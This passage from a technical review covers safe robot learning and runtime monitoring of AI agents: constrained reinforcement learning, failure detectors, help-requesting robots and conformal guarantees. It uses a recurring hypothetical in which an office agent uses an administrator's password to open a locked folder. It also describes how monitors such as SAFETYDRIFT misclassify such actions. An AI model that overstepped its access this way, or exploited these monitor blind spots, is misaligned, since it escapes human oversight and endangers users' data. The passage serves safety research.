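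Mixing collisions into the training data gave the worst result on both measures, with 80.8% success and 14.8% collisions. The comparison is imperfect because collisions made up 10% of the mixed dataset but only 1.5% of the examples used to train the separate value estimate. Using a value estimate without collision data gave 83.3% success and 12.3% collisions, so part of the small improvement over behaviour cloning may be unrelated to failures.

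The collisions also came from a different trained policy in simulation, so they may not match the mistakes the learner would make. Wang and colleagues tested the trained robots in real rooms, where their robot avoided a pedestrian who appeared suddenly. For these tests, they report example runs rather than collision rates.

### A price for each violation

Reinforcement learning can use violations from the robot's own runs without a person to correct them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, give a robot a reward for completing its task and a separate cost for each safety violation. Training aims to

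maximise J_reward subject to J_cost ≤ b,

where J is the expected total over a run and b is the allowed cost. In practice, the training program looks for a policy with a high value of

J_reward − λ(J_cost − b),

and raises the penalty λ while the average cost is above b. For example, if finishing a task earns 1 and hitting a glass costs 1, a run that does both adds 0.5 to the total when λ is 0.5. When λ has risen to 3, the same run subtracts 2, and the robot does better by leaving the task unfinished.

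The limit applies to the average, so b = 0.1 would allow one collision in every ten runs, or ten collisions in one run out of 100.

The robot trained in simulated homes drawn from a set of 150,000. Zhang and colleagues defined five kinds of hazard: tight corners, obstacles no longer in view, fragile objects near the target, objects balanced on an edge, and dangerous equipment such as a lit stove. The table compares SafeVLA with an earlier reinforcement-learning method that rewards only task success.

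| Task | Success, reward only | Success, SafeVLA | Cost per run, reward only | Cost per run, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Pick it up | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Find it and pick it up | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.4 | 8.1 |

SafeVLA reduced the total safety cost over the three tasks by 83.58% and slightly raised success, but it still averaged about eight violations per run on the longest task. On that task, a model trained only by imitation succeeded in 14% of runs with a safety cost of 14.0. Compared with that model, the method that rewarded only success made the robot much better at the task but roughly tripled the safety cost.

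### Separating reward from recovery

A penalty on total cost can make a robot too cautious where there is no danger, and still not cautious enough where there is. *ShieldVLA* trains a safety critic to estimate whether the robot can stay safe from its current state. If ℓ(s) is the present safety margin, with negative values for a violation, the critic learns

Q_safe(s, a) = (1 − γ)ℓ(s) + γ × min[ℓ(s), best Q_safe in the next state],

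where γ is slightly below 1. Suppose the mug is still clear of the glass, so ℓ is 0.3, but it is moving so fast that the best value in the next state is −0.2. With γ = 0.9, the critic's value is 0.03 − 0.18 = −0.15, which warns of the collision before it happens.

When the safety value is above a small threshold, training uses only the task reward. Below the threshold, training does not use the reward and changes the robot's action in whichever direction raises the safety value. The robot learns to recover without a demonstration, provided that the critic is accurate near the danger.

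The comparison with SafeVLA covers five simulated environments. Success here means that the robot reached the goal without any violation.

| Environment | Safe success, SafeVLA | Safe success, ShieldVLA | Cost per run, SafeVLA | Cost per run, ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car | 22% | 32% | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Small wheeled robot | 34% | 54% | 14.6 | 6.9 |
| Home navigation | 59% | 68% | 1.8 | 1.4 |
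| Fetching objects | 34% | 49% | 9.0 | 5.5 |
| Robot arm | 34% | 45% | 13.4 | 3.5 |

The paper reports an average cost reduction of 57%. Averaging the reductions in the five environments gives about 47%, and calculating the reduction from the total costs gives 55%. Any of these would be a large improvement, but in three of the five environments, about half or more of the runs still failed or included a violation.

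In a further test on the wheeled robot, the researchers kept the critic but used it as an ordinary penalty, without the switch between reward and recovery. The cost was 7.8, close to ShieldVLA's 6.9, but safe success was only 33%. This suggests that the critic accounts for most of the safety gain over SafeVLA, and the switch for most of the gain in safe success.

The critic learns alongside the policy and can reuse violations from earlier runs many times. It still needs enough runs that come close to unsafe, and *ShieldVLA* acknowledges that these are hard to get where unsafe events are very rare. The paper has no results from a physical robot yet.

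### Practising in a predicted video

*SafeDojo* moves the exploration into a learned video model. The policy proposes eight movements at a time, and the model predicts the next eight camera frames. One network uses these frames to classify whether the task is complete, and another predicts the chance of contact with an obstacle at each step. A run's risk score is the average over its 16 riskiest steps, so a brief collision still raises the score of a long run that is otherwise safe.

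Training compares 16 imagined runs from the same starting point. It favours those with higher reward and lower cost, and gives more weight to cost when the average predicted risk exceeds 0.2.

The researchers tested the trained policies on 16 tasks with obstacles in an ordinary physics simulator. The table reports task success and safety separately. The collision-free rates are averages of the paper's results for each task.

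| Method | Task success | Collision-free runs | Success without collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe demonstrations only | 52.1% | 63.9% | 39.0% |
| SafeVLA | 54.3% | 71.3% | 45.0% |
| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 72.8% | 53.3% |

The robot trained only by imitation hit an obstacle in 36% of its own runs, even though all its demonstrations were collision-free. SafeDojo reduced this to 27%, almost the same as SafeVLA's 29%, so most of SafeDojo's advantage over SafeVLA in safe success comes from finishing more tasks. When the researchers moved the obstacles to places not used in training, the two methods had nearly equal safe success (49.6% for SafeDojo and 49.5% for SafeVLA), and SafeVLA avoided collisions slightly more often (in 75.9% of runs, compared with 73.8%).

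On real arms, SafeDojo completed 76% of 50 trials, and completed 70% without touching the obstacle. The figures for SafeVLA were 40% and 36%. Another method, which like SafeDojo trained in a video model but had no safety cost, completed 66% of trials but only 22% without contact. Training in a video model improved task success without making the robot safe, and the safety cost probably explains much of the difference in contact.

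### What it costs to collect violations

For each group of four tasks, SafeDojo trained its video model and contact predictor on 750 simulated runs with collisions and 750 safe ones. It then trained the policy inside the video model without more simulator runs. One SafeVLA model in the same comparison went through 4,282 unsafe runs. On real robots, unsafe runs like these could break objects.

In these four studies of collisions and safety costs, every violation used for training happened in simulation. Some real robots hit obstacles later, when the researchers tested the trained policies. To adapt SafeDojo to real arms, the researchers used 50 collision-free demonstrations per task and no unsafe ones. *SafeDojo* notes that errors in its predicted video can build up over a long run. Its contact labels also do not distinguish a light touch from a hard blow.

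RaC mainly requires the operator's time, and the operator tries to step in before anything breaks. Correcting a robot after real harm would be more expensive, and a safety penalty doesn't necessarily teach the robot how to behave afterward. If a program penalizes a robot arm once for breaking a glass but has no rule about the broken pieces, the arm can still earn its full reward by moving through them as it continues to clear the table.

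## Can a deployed system tell that it has left its training data?

A deployed system will probably still reach some states missing from its training data, whichever training method developers use. A detector that runs alongside the policy might flag such a state in time for a person to step in, and that person's response could then become a new demonstration. Detecting these states during a run is harder than measuring the distance between finished rollouts and training data, because the detector has only the run so far.

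### Three kinds of signal

One signal is disagreement among several trained copies of the policy. The copies tend to choose similar actions where the demonstrations make clear what to do, and different actions elsewhere. *EnsembleDAgger* trains ten copies and uses the variance of their actions to measure uncertainty. In its test on balancing a pendulum, this uncertainty was low mainly near the training states. A rule that compared the learner's action with the expert's was less reliable, because the two sometimes agreed by chance in unfamiliar states. But the copies can all make the same mistake. For example, if every demonstration used the administrator's password to open a locked folder, all the copies would use it too.

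Training ten copies of a large model takes a lot of compute, so some researchers sample several actions from one model instead. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) point out in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* that these actions may differ for harmless reasons, such as when a robot could pass an obstacle on either side. They therefore measure whether the sampled actions fall into clear groups rather than how far apart the actions are.

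A second signal is distance from the training states, usually measured in a network's internal features. Römer and colleagues use a network with fixed random weights and train a second network to reproduce its outputs on successful runs. The second network's error is larger on unfamiliar inputs, so it serves as a measure of distance. However, an unfamiliar state may be harmless. *SAFE* (2025) notes that current vision-language-action models succeed at 30–60% of tasks they were not trained on, so a detector that treats every new task as a failure would often be wrong.

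The third signal is a learned predictor of failure. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, define

risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a),

where Q is the estimated probability that the robot will reach its goal, with later success counting slightly less. This can flag a familiar state that demands precision, such as moving a fork close to someone's mouth. Because the estimate is reliable only near the states it was trained on, their robot asks for help if either novelty or risk is high.

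Römer and colleagues' method instead raises an alarm only when the observations are unfamiliar and the policy's actions are uncertain at the same time. This reduces false alarms, but it misses cases where the policy acts confidently in an unfamiliar state.

*SAFE* compares the signals on robot policies in simulation. The table shows the AUC for telling failed runs from successful ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

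| Signal | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of ten sampled actions | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Distance in feature space (best measure on new tasks) | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Learned failure predictor (best version on new tasks) | 0.81 | 0.78 |

The distance measure's performance dropped the most on new tasks, as expected if it partly detects harmless novelty. It also had an advantage over a pure novelty detector because it compared each state with both failed and successful runs.

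All these scores concern task failure. An office agent that uses the password may well complete the migration, so a predictor trained on task success could rate that action as low-risk.

### A robot that asks for help

In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) train a robot to predict when its supervisor would take over. The supervisor watches only the first two runs and corrects mistakes. For each corrected state, a network learns to score the supervisor's action −1, and the robot's action +1 if it differs from the supervisor's by more than a set amount. Training also passes high scores back to earlier steps, so the robot can ask for help before it makes the mistake.

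The robot requests help from an expert when the score of its next action exceeds a threshold, set at the cutoff for the top 5% of scores for states it has visited. It takes back control once its action is close to the expert's. As the robot improves, its scores fall and it requests help less often.

In a driving simulator, each method could use up to 2,000 steps of the expert's attention. The learner trained with the new method then completed 82% of test drives, compared with 58% for ThriftyDAgger and 84% for the expert. Two methods in which the expert watched every step reached 61% and 62%. In a simple maze of rooms, the new method succeeded in 63% of runs after about 400 expert steps, while ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 42% after 2,000.

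These figures may overstate the saving for a real supervisor. The expert was a trained network, and it still controlled the car for about a quarter of the driving steps. The count also leaves out the effort of switching attention, which Hoque and colleagues include in their measure of a supervisor's burden:

burden = number of handovers × (cost of switching + expert actions per handover).

If each handover takes as much effort as ten expert actions, 400 expert actions spread over 20 handovers take as much effort as 600 actions, and spreading them over 200 handovers raises that to 2,400.

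The evidence that the requests match safety-critical states is mostly indirect. Cai and colleagues call a state safety-critical if the expert brakes suddenly or turns sharply in it. The learner's actions in those states matched the expert's sooner than with ThriftyDAgger or EnsembleDAgger, and after 5,000 steps they matched about as well as under constant supervision. But Cai and colleagues don't report what share of critical states led to a request, or what share of requests came from critical states.

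On a simplified test road, after 2,000 training steps, their robot asked for help only near the traffic cones and the roadblock, while ThriftyDAgger asked along most of the straight road. Their definition would miss dangers that call for a gentle response, such as slowly lowering a slipping mug.

### Why an agent's doubts come late

A language-model agent can state how confident it is. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) asked five models for a confidence score at every step of long research tasks. At the end of a run, the scores separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither these scores nor any measure based on token probabilities did better than 0.60.

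This is probably because agents often change direction. On one benchmark, agents abandoned at least one line of search in 87% of runs, so a low early score might apply to an approach the agent later dropped. The researchers recommend waiting until the run ends and restarting if confidence is low. That works for a research question, but restarting a file migration doesn't restore a deleted file.

### Predicting a violation from the steps so far

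Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, predict harm from what an agent has done, without asking whether its situation is familiar. They ran Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated office and technical tasks, which produced 357 runs with 2,947 steps. After each step, they recorded three things:

- the most sensitive data the agent had accessed so far, from none to credentials;
- the most powerful kind of tool it had used so far, from reading files to using the network;
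- whether its actions could be undone.

Fixed rules based on tool names and file sensitivity labelled 85% of steps, and a language model labelled the rest. Twelve more rules mapped each combination of labels to one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. For example, a run counts as violated once the agent accesses sensitive data and then takes an irreversible action over the network, such as sending an email.

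The researchers then counted how often runs moved from each level to each other level. With these frequencies in a matrix P, the chance of a violation within h steps from level i is

[Pʰ] in row i, column "violated".

From the mild level, 13% of steps led to a violation, 74% stayed at mild, and 13% moved to elevated. From elevated, the chance of a violation at the next step was 7%. The chance of a violation within two steps of the mild level is therefore 0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07, or about 24%. Within five steps it is 46%. The monitor uses a separate matrix for each of four types of task and raises an alarm when the chance of a violation passes a threshold.

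On 72 test runs, it caught 36 of the 38 violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, and raised false alarms in 4 of the 34 safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately caught 20 violations and raised 13 false alarms.

However, the type of task may explain nearly all of this result. Across the full dataset, violations occurred in all 100 communication runs and 80 of 100 data-handling runs, but in only 4 of 90 system-administration runs and 2 of 67 debugging runs. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task before it began would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (97%), with false alarms in 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%), compared with 95% and 12% for the monitor. The other methods in the comparison did not use the type of task in this way.

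The 100% violation rate is partly a result of how the rules label actions. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that their rules can't detect whether an agent removed the private details before sending an email. Suppose the office agent has read the file containing the administrator's password and then emails the folder's owner to ask for access. The rules would label this safe request a violation. If the agent instead ran a command that used the password to open the folder, the rules would label that only critical, one level below a violation, as long as they treated the command as reversible. OpenAI's monitor, which reads the whole trajectory, could in principle distinguish these two actions.

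### What conformal prediction guarantees

Many detectors set their alarm threshold by conformal prediction, which uses a model's scores to build a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. Suppose a developer has 99 labelled examples that were not used in training and wants a rate of 90%. For each example, the developer computes a score, such as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer, and takes the 90th smallest as the threshold. If the threshold is 0.7, the set for a new case contains every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.3.

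If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 examples, its score is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 possible ranks. So it has at least a 90% chance of being within the threshold, no matter how poor the model is.

Statisticians call this rate "coverage", but it is different from the coverage of states by training data. A model that always lists every possible answer has 100% conformal coverage, even if its training data include none of the situations it meets. The rate is also an average over cases, so, like average imitation error, it can hide failures in rare but dangerous cases.

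The failure detectors in *SAFE* and in Römer and colleagues' study guarantee a limit only on false alarms. Developers calibrate them on successful runs, so they can ensure that at most, say, 10% of similar successful runs trigger an alarm, but they have no matching guarantee about how many failures the detectors catch. An advantage of this calibration is that it needs no failed runs, and *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) reports detecting unseen robot failures with a detector that used no failure data at all.

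### When the guarantee falls to zero

The guarantee depends on the calibration data resembling the cases in deployment. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, tested the guarantee on agents that first sort network traffic into categories, such as normal or a type of attack, and then identify the specific attack. Across six language models and two datasets, the answer sets contained the correct answer at both stages in an average of 92.7% of cases, against a target of 90%.

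Li then applied each model's first stage, with its threshold unchanged, to traffic from the other dataset. In all 12 tests, none of the sets for the 2,000 cases contained the right category.

In one test, Gemma-2 9B still ranked the right category first for 78% of the new traffic. But it had been almost certain of its answers on familiar traffic, so calibration had set a threshold that only near-certain answers could pass. In another test, an answer needed a probability of at least 0.988 to pass, and the model gave no right answer more than 0.866. A model with less extreme confidence might have lost only part of its coverage.

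The collapse was easy to notice because between 96% and 100% of the sets were empty, when at most about 5% should be on familiar data. An operator could therefore spot the shift without knowing any right answers. But in the test with 96% empty sets, the other 4% (about 86 cases) contained only wrong answers and would not have looked unusual.

On a long task, compounding error can break the same assumption even if the data source stays the same. One remedy is to calibrate on more varied runs. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) added distracting objects and reworded instructions, reran the robot's policy, and used these runs to train and calibrate the detector from *SAFE*. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught, rose from 0.41 to 0.54 for one policy on a real robot and from 0.75 to 0.81 for another.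 But always predicting failure would have scored 0.73 and 0.77, respectively. Someone also has to think of the right variations in advance.

*Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) presents a method that updates its uncertainty estimate during use, based on occasional labels from the expert, and requests more labels when the expert's behaviour appears to have changed.

### What to do after an alarm

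An alarm can stop the system or bring in a person, but it does not supply the right action. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) found that uncertainty measures identified an agent's failed runs with an AUC of up to 0.73. But intervening at a random step in runs that would have succeeded lowered the agent's score by an average of up to 0.14 for one model and up to 0.32 for another.

False alarms matter more when harm is rare. If one run in 100 led to a violation and a monitor had the detection and false-alarm rates of *SAFETYDRIFT*, 10,000 runs would produce about 95 correct alarms and 1,170 false ones. Only about one alarm in 13 would be real, so a supervisor might start to ignore the alarms.

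When the detector raises an alarm, the system can usefully ask a person what action to take. ThriftyDAgger adds the person's actions to the training data after each run, but the new data will still lack any state that the detector does not flag.

The timing of the alarm affects what the person can demonstrate. If the alarm goes off when the office agent reaches the locked folder, the person can show it how to avoid the harm, but once the agent has used the password, the person can only demonstrate how to recover.
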